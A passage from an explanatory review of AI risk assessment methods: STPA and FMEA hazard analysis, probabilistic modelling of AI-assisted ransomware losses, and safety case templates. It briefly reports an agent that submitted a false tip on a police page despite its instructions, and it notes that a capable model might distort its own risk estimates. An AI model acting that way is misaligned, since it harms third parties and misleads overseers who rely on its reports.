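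They tested the idea on a formal model of the agent, using a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program found leaks only when the rules were absent, and ordinary rescheduling still worked with the rules in place. This is good evidence that an agent can follow the rules and still be useful, but the test covered a model of the agent rather than a working product. It also assumed correct labels, and a rule against sending private data doesn't protect a private appointment that somebody has labelled public. They also suggest a stricter policy that would bar the agent from sending email after it has read the calendar. If that bar lasted for the rest of the task, it would also block the notifications that the other rule requires.

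An analysis covers only the control actions on the diagram. Brinsa (2026), in *Safe, as They See It*, a commentary on an Anthropic disclosure, describes an agent that had to carry out example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions ruled out logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but nothing ruled out submitting forms in general. On a police page about an unsolved killing, the agent submitted a false tip, which a spam filter caught. An analyst who had listed "submit a form" as a control action, instead of just copying the list of prohibitions, would have had to consider when submitting one could be unsafe.

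### Published analyses of AI systems

Mylius applied STPA to a frontier AI system for which other researchers had sketched a safety case. Mylius traced one loss and one hazard to four unsafe control actions and found causes that the sketch had not spelled out, some technical and some organisational, such as security staff who lack the authority to enforce a shutdown. The sketch was not meant to be complete, so its gaps are weak evidence that STPA is better than other methods, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. But as far as outsiders could tell, developers were not using one. Their published safety frameworks mentioned workshops and expert discussions but did not describe any structured way to identify hazards.

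Hazard analysis need not take much staff time. Mylius cites a Google pilot on the reliability of its services in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found a set of defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to text-to-image models, after interviewing eight developers and evaluators and holding workshops with 15 artists. They analysed three parts of the process.

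| Part of the process | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| An artist's use of the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals mean little, because analysts decide how finely to divide a failure and both lists were deliberately partial. For the training data, FMEA mostly identified filters that remove too much or too little. Both methods also identified a less familiar problem, a filter for non-English text that deletes new English words. These words often come from marginalised groups, so the model might be unable to draw what artists from those groups ask for. Only STPA revealed that the team responsible for ethics might send its filtering requirements too late for the engineers to use them. The same lead author carried out all six analyses, so what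 they found with the first method could have informed their use of the second.

Mylius suggests that a structured method also makes it easier to give part of the analysis to language models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to tools that do this. The hazards it reports include unlogged model calls, reports released with unresolved validation errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. These hazards lie in the software and procedures around the model, so testing the model alone would miss them.

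Once analysts have a list of hazards, they need ways to detect them. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 papers and traced each from an attribute of the system to a hazard and then to a harm. In lending, the attribute might be how a model distributes approvals between groups. This distribution becomes a hazard when it fails a criterion, such as equal approval rates, and the harm falls on people who do not get loans.

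Of these measures, 57.3% examine the model, 42.6% its output, and only 25.4% how users interact with the output (some examine more than one). The review also found little guidance on thresholds. Most existing measures would therefore do little to detect a late requirement or a user who approves without reading. But the main search stopped at August 2023, so the review misses most research on AI agents.

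### How much the lists miss

*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that it is hard to tell whether any method finds all the causes of a hazard. Researchers could check a method's list of causes against everything that goes wrong over a system's lifetime, but they usually just compare methods with each other. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), participants who used STPA on software scored 12% higher for effectiveness than those who used FMEA and 21% higher than those who used fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of failures. The STPA group also took 22 minutes longer than the FMEA group and 28 minutes longer than the fault-tree group, so some of its advantage may come from the extra time.

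Hospitals have provided a rare check of hazard analysis against real events. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, had two teams each carry out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, then compared the results with the hospital's incident reports. The teams missed the failures that staff reported most often, and their scores did not correlate with the incident data. Incident reports are also incomplete, which could explain the poor correlation but is much less likely to explain why the teams missed the failures reported most often.

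The length of the list also varies widely. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that published analyses of radiosurgery, a precise form of radiation treatment, identify from 86 to 409 failure modes. Differences in equipment and scope probably account for part of this range. If one AI developer reports 400 hazards and another reports 90, the difference does not show that the first developer's system is more dangerous or its analysis more thorough.

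### Ranking brings the measurement problem back

A team can't fix 409 failure modes at once, so in FMEA, analysts score each one from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three scores to get a *risk priority number* and deal with the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

Take two failures of the email agent. Sending a house deposit to a fraudster might score 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection, and ordering the wrong printer paper might score 3, 6 and 5:

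9 × 2 × 5 = 90

3 × 6 × 5 = 90

The method ranks the two equally, though the first could ruin the user. The scores are ordinal, meaning they order the levels but do not fix the distances between them. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but not necessarily three times as bad, so the product of the scores has no clear meaning.

Suppose the fraud loses a £50,000 deposit once in 100,000 orders, while the wrong paper wastes £10 once in 100 orders. The expected loss per order is 50p for the fraud and 10p for the paper, so the fraud is five times worse. If the fraud happens once in a million orders, its expected loss falls to 5p and the paper is worse. A team could reasonably give either fraud rate an occurrence score of 2. The team made its list without knowing how often each failure happens per order or how much it costs, but it would need both measures to find out which failure deserves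 attention first.

The scores also depend on who gives them. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, staff rated the same radiotherapy process, and the highest risk priority number ranged from 90 to 420 across raters. *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* advises against directly comparing numbers from different groups. A regulator therefore could not simply set one maximum score for all AI developers.

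Teams often use 100 as the cut-off for action. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* adopts it partly to keep the number of failures manageable. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* links it to a target of 90% reliability, apparently because 100 is a tenth of the highest possible score, 1,000. But the products of three scores cluster at the low end, and 513 of the 1,000 possible combinations come to at least 100. The cut-off does not correspond to a tolerable rate of harm to patients.

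Khlaaf recommends a framework, based on an American military standard, that avoids multiplying severity by frequency. Analysts give each hazard a severity category from 1 to 4 and a frequency letter from A to E, so a hazard might be "2B". The framework still depends on judgements about which harms are equally severe. Its "critical" category includes both discrimination that may cause mental or physical harm and a considerable loss of assets. Khlaaf calls estimating failure probabilities for AI an open problem and leaves it outside the framework.

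STPA does not score likelihood, so analysts can set priorities by how much they care about each loss. This works well for choosing where to begin, but it gives them no basis for deciding that a scenario is too unlikely to justify another safeguard. That decision would require the probabilities that a probabilistic risk assessment estimates.

### Where the system ends

All three methods assume that analysts know what they are analysing. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes the first step of safety assurance as drawing a boundary between the system and its environment. Designers overlook risks they are responsible for if the boundary is too small, and must answer for risks they cannot control if it is too large. In the email agent example, analysts may miss the duplicate order if they leave the spam filter outside the boundary, but including it makes the agent's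 developer answer for another company's software.

Engineers call the defined range of conditions in which a system is meant to operate its *operational design domain*. For a self-driving car, it might be motorways in clear weather. General-purpose models have no such defined range. Long adds that assurance usually concerns intended use rather than attacks. Neither restriction suits the email agent, because its operating conditions include any message someone might send it, and some senders will be fraudsters.

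Long concludes that applying these methods to advanced AI immediately raises the unsolved scientific questions of agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they make decisions. Khlaaf takes a more practical approach and argues that assessors should carry out a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model, just as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

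Khlaaf lists categories for analysts to combine in these assessments, including the application, the people involved and the groups at risk of discrimination. The 17 example applications and 19 protected characteristics alone make 323 pairs. An assessment of one application needs only a fraction of these pairs, but the provider of a general chatbot serves all 17 applications. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also notes that frontier AI serves many purposes, and puts defining the harms and acceptable risks first in its list of regulatory gaps.

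Analysing the deployed system instead of the model works well for many products. Doshi and colleagues concentrate on agents with a single task because precise safety requirements are hard to write for a general-purpose one. A hospital that uses a model to draft discharge letters can say who will use it, what information goes in, which doctor signs the letter and what could go wrong, without knowing everything else the model can do.

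Analysing each deployment separately can miss risks that arise across deployments. If agents at a thousand companies use the same model and all pay the same fake invoice, each company's analysis will include only its own bad payment, not the total loss. One company's buying agent may also interact with another company's selling agent in ways that neither company has examined. A criminal who downloads a model also creates a deployed system, but will not analyse its hazards. When a supplier replaces the model, every customer may need to revise its causal scenarios at the same time.

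The model's developer is best placed to look for these shared risks. STPA allows this because its control structures can include customers, suppliers and regulators as well as software. The developer could treat a model update as a control action and customers' incident reports as feedback. It would still have to work out which uses could make an update hazardous, and for a general-purpose model that list is open-ended.

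## Probabilistic risk assessment: estimating the cost of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance and cost of an accident by breaking it into steps and assigning a probability to each. Researchers have recently tried this on AI, mainly on cyberattacks, where much of the harm is financial and past crimes give them a starting point for their estimates.

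### Fault trees and event trees

In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. Take a plant with two backup generators, using invented figures. The plant has no emergency power only if both generators fail, which engineers draw as an AND gate. A generator fails if it has no fuel or if its engine won't start, which is an OR gate. If fuel is missing 0.5% of the time and the engine won't start 1.5% of the time, each generator fails about 2% of the time, and the chance that both fail is

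0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

Now suppose both generators draw on the same tank. Missing fuel then disables both at once, and the chance becomes

0.005 + (0.995 × 0.015 × 0.015) ≈ 0.0052

This is thirteen times higher, though no single part has become less reliable.

An event tree works forwards from an initial problem and branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system succeeds or fails. Suppose the plant loses its grid connection once in ten years, emergency power fails in 0.52% of those cases, and a steam-driven pump, the last backup, fails in one case in 20. The frequency of core damage by this route is 0.1 × 0.0052 × 0.05, or about once in 38,000 reactor-years. Analysts add up the frequencies of all the routes they have found and compare the total with the NRC's goal of no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years.

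These calculations work because engineers can list a reactor's components, have data on how often each one fails, and can specify in advance most of the ways it might fail. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that general-purpose AI differs on all three counts. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts whose failure rates can be combined, as engineers do with a power grid's generators, lines and breakers. Developers also keep changing their models, and an AI system may find ways to meet its objectives that its designers never considered. The paper compares the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

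### Breaking down the attack instead of the AI

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, avoid part of this problem by breaking down the attack and leaving the AI whole. Criminals who want to extort money from a company still have to get into its network, move around inside it and lock its files, with or without AI. The AI only changes the numbers at each step. The method comes from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), and has six steps:

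1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a kind of attack.
2. Describe each scenario by the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage when it does.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who get no useful help from AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI can do, in this case scores on two hacking benchmarks.
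5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI with a given score. The change is an estimate of uplift, the increase in what people can do, or in the damage they can cause, that is due to help from AI.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the total yearly loss.

Suppose criminals attack a certain kind of company 200 times a year, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected loss is

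200 × 0.05 × $2 million = $20 million a year

With AI, they attack 300 times and succeed 8% of the time:

300 × 0.08 × $2 million = $48 million a year

The AI therefore adds $28 million. But if experts' estimates of the success rate with AI range from 5% to 15%, the total runs from $30 million to $90 million, and the amount the AI adds runs from $10 million to $70 million. A threefold range in the success rate thus produces a sevenfold range in the amount the AI adds, which is the figure that matters most for a decision about the AI.

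Murray and colleagues built nine scenarios, from amateurs who redirect a company's invoices to a state that steals designs from a weapons maker. They measure all harm in dollars, which gives the scenarios a common unit but leaves out harms that dollars don't capture, including deaths if an attack cuts off a hospital's power. They also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. This was a sensible use of scarce expert time, but readers cannot infer from the nine scenarios how often AI helps attackers in general.

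### A baseline for ransomware

One scenario shows how much judgement goes into a baseline. In it, gangs of about ten people attack firms with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in internet-facing software. They copy the firm's data, encrypt the originals, and demand a ransom.

To estimate the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues start with about 700 "affiliates", the criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. They assume that 200 of these are gangs of the right size and that 40% of those gangs target firms of this size, which leaves 80. They then estimate that 40% of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those that do both get in through a software flaw. The result is about ten gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. Figures for the share that both steal and encrypt data range from 30% to 96% in their sources, partly because the sources count different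 things. Raising this share from 40% to 80% would double the estimated number of gangs and therefore the estimated total loss.

There is no agreed definition of an attack, which makes the number of attacks per gang hard to estimate. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, or about 160,000 for each of the 3,000 criminals that Murray and colleagues estimate are active. That source may have counted every malicious email or automated scan. Murray and colleagues count an attack only when a gang tries to exploit a flaw it has found. They estimated that a gang has enough staff for about 150 attacks a year, got 350 from past cases, and settled on 200.

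For the chance of success, they multiply the probabilities of the individual steps, such as 65% for spreading through the network, 90% for collecting the data and 80% for encrypting the files. The product of all the steps is 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and $165,000 in ransom, because about 30% of victims pay and the average payment is about $550,000. The total is

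10 gangs × 200 attacks × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

They check this against the criminals' income. If all 3,000 criminals earned as much as the members of these ten gangs, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. One estimate of actual payments in 2024 is $813 million. The agreement is encouraging, but the check covers only ransoms, and recovery costs make up 80% of the damage.

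### Using test scores to predict crime

The researchers then linked these quantities to what AI can do, using Cybench, a set of about 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which contains real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. The experts estimated each quantity for an AI able to solve all tasks up to a given level of difficulty.

Some of the links are weak. The researchers use Cybench to predict the size of ransoms because it has cryptography tasks, and better encryption might strengthen a criminal's bargaining position. But they acknowledge that ransom payments may have little to do with either benchmark. The experts disagreed about whether an AI good at hacking would also be good at negotiating.

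Placing a real AI on this scale is also difficult. The best agent on BountyBench had found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. Murray and colleagues added these ranks to get 113. Since the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, they treated the agent as one that could solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones, so the experts were judging a rather different AI from the real one.

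Cybench probably no longer distinguishes between the best models. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of its tasks in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 55% by October 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already solved 99% of the easy tasks, so only the harder ones could distinguish it from a better model, and models have improved a great deal since then. The best score on BountyBench was 12.5%, which left more room for improvement, but even then its public leaderboard had no results for newer models. Once an AI solves every task in a benchmark, the method would give a far more capable AI the same estimate.

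### Human and simulated experts

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For the ransomware scenario, each specialist estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. For each of these 50 estimates, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons and answered again.

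The experts often disagreed about crime rather than software. Some argued that AI would bring in few new gangs, because the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation is being accepted. LockBit, once the best known of these operations, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought criminals could reuse old ransomware code without joining an established operation. Some answers were careless. One expert's estimate for the AI-assisted case was a third of the baseline, so the expert may have ignored the baseline figure.

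This took too much time to repeat for all nine scenarios, so the other eight use simulated experts. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional personas and asked each for estimates, which one human specialist then checked for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total loss was sometimes more than ten times the simulated estimate.

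Nobody knows which group's estimates are more accurate. Agreement on probabilities is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probability that starts at 80% or 90% cannot rise much. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI to estimate the risks of AI is circular, and that a more capable model might have reasons to distort its answers.

### The estimates and their spread

Each expert's answers become a curve showing how likely that expert considers each value. For probabilities, the researchers use a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. For quantities such as the number of gangs, they stretch the same kind of curve between a lowest value a and a highest value b, with its peak at the most likely value m. In this version, known as a PERT distribution, the average is

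(a + 4m + b) / 6

A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values many times to show how the results are spread. In each run, it picks one expert, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's curves, and calculates the loss. Because each run uses only one expert, the estimates of someone who is pessimistic about every step stay together.

The table gives the results for the ransomware scenario. The figures with AI come from 100,000 draws based on the simulated experts. Each cell shows the most likely value, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

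| Quantity | Without AI | With the AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.65m ($0.3m–$1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m–$1.8m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–$1.5m) |
| Total loss per year | $102m | $103m ($8.8m–$1.75bn) | $196m ($30m–$2.9bn) |

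The upper end of the range for the AI of late 2025 is about 200 times the lower end. The researchers found that the four quantities contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty, so better data on any one of them would not narrow the range much.

The $102 million and $103 million figures are not comparable, so the small gap between them does not show that AI added almost nothing. The $102 million baseline is a simple product of best guesses, while $103 million is the most likely value in a simulated distribution with a long upper tail. The most likely value of a product can be well below the product of its factors' most likely values. In the simulation, the most likely values for the ten uncertain steps, including payment of the ransom, multiply to 3.7%, but the most likely overall chance of success is 1.6%. Murray and colleagues therefore measure the increase by comparing averages.

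On that measure, AI raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The exceptions were espionage and ransomware against large companies. A possible explanation from the simulated experts was that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but the researchers also found a statistical cause. The simulated experts' ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, and this alone lowers an average. Suppose the baseline for the number of gangs has a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 40. Its average is (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5. If an estimator keeps the best guess of 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average falls by about a quarter, to 10, even though the estimator never suggested that AI would reduce the number of gangs.

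It is also unclear whether the totals are too high or too low. The researchers assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders do not improve, and both assumptions raise the estimates. The cautious simulated experts and out-of-date benchmark scores lower them. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Bands and Bayesian networks

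Wisakanto and colleagues propose a less precise approach. For new or very rare events with little historical data, assessors choose one band for likelihood and another for severity, each typically spanning a factor of ten. They record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the bands into a report card for all the risks assessed. The approach is meant for a much wider set of harms than cybercrime, including indirect harm to society.

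Bands avoid false precision, but they can also hide real changes. In the toy example, $20 million, $48 million and $90 million all fall between $10 million and $100 million, so the band shows neither the experts' disagreement nor the effect of the AI. Multiplying a likelihood band by a damage band also produces a wider band. If the likelihood is between one in 1,000 and one in 100 and the damage is between $100 million and $1 billion, the expected loss could be between $100,000 and $10 million. The ransomware estimate with late-2025 AI extends across four tenfold bands, so a single one would be too narrow for it.

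Jackson and colleagues had earlier proposed a method for deciding whether a cyber threat has crossed a risk threshold. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that point to it. Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks, but to add up the losses from a particular attack. Jackson and colleagues describe their earlier method as focusing less on the details of each attack and more on the system around it, including defences. The method calculates the probability of crossing the threshold, which could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

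In the toy example, suppose the threshold is $50 million a year, and the experts consider success rates of 5%, 8% and 15% equally likely. These rates correspond to losses of $30 million, $48 million and $90 million, so the probability of crossing the threshold is one in three. Testers then use the AI in 20 realistic trial attacks, and three succeed. This result is about four times as likely with a true rate of 15% as with a rate of 5%. By Bayes' rule, the three rates now have probabilities of about 13%, 32% and 55%, so the probability of crossing the threshold has risen to about 55%.

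This approach suits regulation because new evidence changes the answer in a way that others can check. But somebody has to choose the $50 million threshold and decide whether a 55% chance of exceeding it is enough to stop a release. Large networks are hard to fill in. A yes-or-no variable that depends on three other yes-or-no variables needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot show attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other.

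### Objections from a workshop

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, published in September 2026, draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Several of its authors, including Murray, build these risk models, so its criticisms come largely from people who want the method to succeed.

The list of hazards for a general-purpose AI is open-ended, and a total that leaves out unknown scenarios is too low by an unknown amount. Participants suggested that many current estimates may be lower bounds. Breaking down the attack helps only for attacks that people already know about. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking a uranium-processing plant. If this never happens today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero.

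Another difficulty is that the quantities in a model may rise and fall together. A model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten has 45. Most current models assume that none are related. Jackson and colleagues consider this assumption rarely justified, since an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection.

Assuming that the steps of an attack succeed independently can make the risk look much smaller than it is. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an AI is equally likely to be good at hacking, with a 90% chance of success at each step, or bad at it, with a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying the five averages gives 3.1%. But a good AI would complete the attack 59% of the time and a bad one almost never, so the actual chance of success is about 30%, nearly ten times as high.

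Murray and colleagues reduce this error in two ways. They ask experts for the probability of each step given the AI's benchmark score and success at the previous step, and they draw all the values in a simulation from the same expert. Their model therefore doesn't treat the attack steps as fully independent. But it leaves out other links. For instance, if AI makes attacks more profitable, more criminals may take them up.

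Victims' losses can also be correlated. In a comment to the US Treasury, the think tank FDD (2026) warns that a single flaw found with AI could affect thousands of organisations that share the same infrastructure. In the toy example, 300 independent attacks with an 8% chance of success would cost between about $30 million and $66 million in most years. If all 300 depended on one shared flaw, with an 8% chance that exploiting it works, the loss would be zero in most years but $600 million in about one year in twelve. The expected loss is $48 million a year in both cases, so it would not show that an insurer could survive the first pattern and go bankrupt in the second.

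Researchers will also lose their baseline as criminals build AI into their routine work, because nobody will be able to observe what those criminals would have done without it. Murray and colleagues used figures from the previous two or three years, when they believe AI gave attackers little help. If ransomware costs $48 million in some future year, it will be hard to tell whether AI added $28 million or $5 million. Workshop participants thought researchers might then have to measure uplift through experiments with recruited volunteers.

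Researchers usually check a risk model by comparing its predictions with past events. There are no such events for catastrophic AI risks, and the records disagree even for ordinary cybercrime. Among the sources Murray and colleagues consulted, one company put the average ransom at about $550,000 and another put it at $2.73 million. A range as wide as $8.8 million to $1.75 billion would also be hard to disprove, because almost any actual loss would fall within it.

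### What a poor estimate is good for

Defenders of these models reply that decision-makers already rely on estimates, mostly unstated. A company that releases an AI because it would be "unlikely to help criminals much" has implicitly estimated the number of attackers, their success rate and the damage they do, but critics can't tell which estimate to dispute. Murray and colleagues publish their estimates so that critics can identify the numbers they disagree with. Jackson and colleagues argue that building the model is useful even before it has numbers, because it shows where evidence is missing and which steps attackers are most likely to fail at.

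A model may also rank options correctly even when its totals are wrong. In the toy example, suppose one safeguard would halve the success rate and another would cut the number of attacks by a third. The table shows the yearly loss based on an optimistic and a pessimistic expert's estimates.

| | Success rate of 5% | Success rate of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $30m | $90m |
| A third fewer attacks | $20m | $60m |
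| Half the success rate | $15m | $45m |

Both experts would choose to halve the success rate, though their totals differ by a factor of three. But if this safeguard costs $25 million a year, only the second expert would buy it, because the first estimates that it would save $15 million a year and the second estimates $45 million. Ranking safeguards requires only their relative effects, while deciding whether to buy one or applying a risk threshold in dollars requires an estimate of the absolute loss.

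This is a good argument for using such models to set priorities if the errors affect every option about equally, but in the published results they may not. Murray and colleagues report that the number of attacks per criminal was not the largest reason for a change in risk in any scenario. Comparisons like this should hold up best, but this one is based on estimates from simulated experts, who gave much lower estimates than humans for this kind of quantity. The ranking might be different with human estimates.

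Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists and weather forecasters do. If the models agree on which safeguard is best, that conclusion is more reliable. If they disagree, researchers can look for the assumption responsible. Agreement would be weaker evidence if all the models used the same benchmarks and simulated experts.

### Pricing a disaster in advance

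Insurers have faced a similar shortage of data with terrorism. They normally estimate future losses from past ones, but large terrorist attacks are too rare and varied for this to work. The US government therefore shares the largest losses with private insurers through its Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes using one of the programme's exercises for the most severe AI risks.

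Each year, in an exercise called a data call, the Treasury describes one imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost them, according to Carpenter's article for AI Frontiers. Some scenarios have involved cyberattacks on cloud providers and data centres. The 2024 scenario was a bomb that spread contamination, and insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business and claims for injured workers in the affected area. An AI version might describe an attack in which criminals use AI to find a flaw in a widely used cloud service and shut down thousands of companies for a week.

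Such an exercise would avoid several of the problems with Murray and colleagues' method. Nobody would have to estimate the number of attackers, their success rate or what they would have done without AI, because the scenario takes the attack as given. Insurers know which companies they cover and for how much, so they could base their answers on actual policies. Adding up the answers would also show how much the whole industry could lose at once, which is the danger FDD describes.

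Asking insurers to estimate their losses from an AI-assisted cyberattack would measure its severity but not its likelihood. If they agreed that an attack would cost them $10 billion, their expected annual loss would be $10 million if the chance of an attack each year were one in 1,000, and $100 million if it were one in 100. The $10 billion estimate could help the government decide how much of the loss to cover or how much money insurers should hold in reserve, but it would not be enough to set a fair premium or to decide whether the AI was safe enough to release. It would also leave out uninsured businesses and most of the harm to the public, because insurers would report only the losses they had agreed to cover.

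## A safety case built on what a model cannot do: the UK cyber template

A probabilistic risk assessment produces an estimate of loss, and somebody then has to argue that the loss is acceptable. A safety case sets out that argument in full, and it doesn't always need a number. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for a safety case about cyberattacks, written by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The template uses an *inability* argument, which holds that a model is safe to release because it could not help attackers much even with its safeguards switched off. The leading models of late 2026 are too good at hacking for this argument to apply, but the template is still a useful worked example of which parts of a safety case depend on agreed measures.

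### How safety cases began

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after the Windscale reactor fire. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as part of a wider shift in regulation, from checking whether operators complied with prescribed rules to setting goals and letting operators show how they would meet them. Regulators did this because the people who design and run a plant know it best and written rules tend to lag behind technology. Other industries adopted safety cases after their own disasters. Regulations in 1992 required them from offshore operators, following the 1988 explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform. The railways adopted them after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and the construction industry did so for high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in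 2017.

This arrangement assumes that somebody is responsible for the risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a University of York critique of AI safety cases, explains that this "duty holder" decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. The system also needs a defined use, described in a British military standard as "a specific application in a specific operating environment". The duty holder keeps a hazard log, a running list of hazards and the measures against them, from the first designs until the system goes out of service. The regulator needs enough expertise to find flaws in the argument and enough power to act on them.

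An oil company can meet these conditions for a platform with a known crew, location and purpose. An AI developer can name a duty holder and keep a hazard log, but a general-purpose model has no single use, and few regulators have both the expertise and the power to challenge the developer's claims about it.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a diagram. Goemans and colleagues use a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), in which a claim is a statement about the world and an argument explains why the evidence supports it. Part of a safety case for the kettle might run as follows:

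- **Claim:** The kettle is acceptably safe in a home kitchen.
- **Argument:** It can hurt people by scalding, electric shock or fire, so it is safe if each of these risks is acceptably low.
- **Claim:** The risk of scalds is acceptably low.
- **Argument:** Serious scalds happen when a kettle tips over and the lid opens, so a lid that holds in tip tests will prevent them.
- **Evidence:** The lid stayed shut in 300 laboratory tip tests.

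Dividing general safety into scalds, shocks and fire is a *decomposition*, which needs a side-claim that the kettle has no other serious hazards. Using laboratory tests in place of kitchens is a *substitution*, which needs a side-claim that the tests resemble real accidents. A *defeater* is a reason the argument might fail, such as limescale that weakens the latch after a year. Even without defeaters, the rule of three allows a failure rate of up to 1% per tip after 300 tests with no failures, so somebody still has to decide whether 1% is low enough.

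Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) expresses the same reasoning with more symbols. It calls claims "goals", arguments "strategies" and evidence "solutions", and it has separate boxes for context ("a home kitchen"), assumptions ("no other serious hazards") and justifications. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because newcomers find it easier to read, though a complete diagram in either notation can still be wrong.

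### The cyber template, claim by claim

Goemans and colleagues start from the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and break it down until they reach claims that a test result can support.

| Step in the argument | Support in the template | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The cyber risk is not "unacceptable" | All the steps below | A stated risk threshold |
| Novel attacks pose no risk | Monitoring, plans to revise the case, plans to shut the model down | A limit on how much harm may occur before the shutdown |
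| The easiest kinds of attack are the only ones that need testing | Expert advice and outside review | Proof that what is easy for people is easy for AI |
| Test puzzles stand for real attacks | Expert advice and experiments | A validated link from indicator to harm |
| The pass mark separates one level of attacker from the next | Tests on people with known skills | Measured scores for real attackers |
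| The tests drew out the model's full ability | Fine-tuning, records of the testing, audits | A way to detect ability that the tests missed |

The template deliberately puts no number on "unacceptable". Its authors believe nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical risk thresholds for frontier AI, so tying test scores to one would suggest false precision. They also leave the choice of threshold to others, because it depends on the benefits of AI as well as its risks. Leaving the number out is more honest than inventing one, but two people could accept every test result in the case and still disagree about whether it proves the top claim.

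They then divide attacks into conventional ones, which use techniques that are "well-understood and currently observed", and novel ones, which use methods that are currently unknown. They consider these categories opposites, so they assume that the two cover every attack. But the definitions are not quite opposites, because a technique that researchers have published but criminals have not yet tried fits neither.

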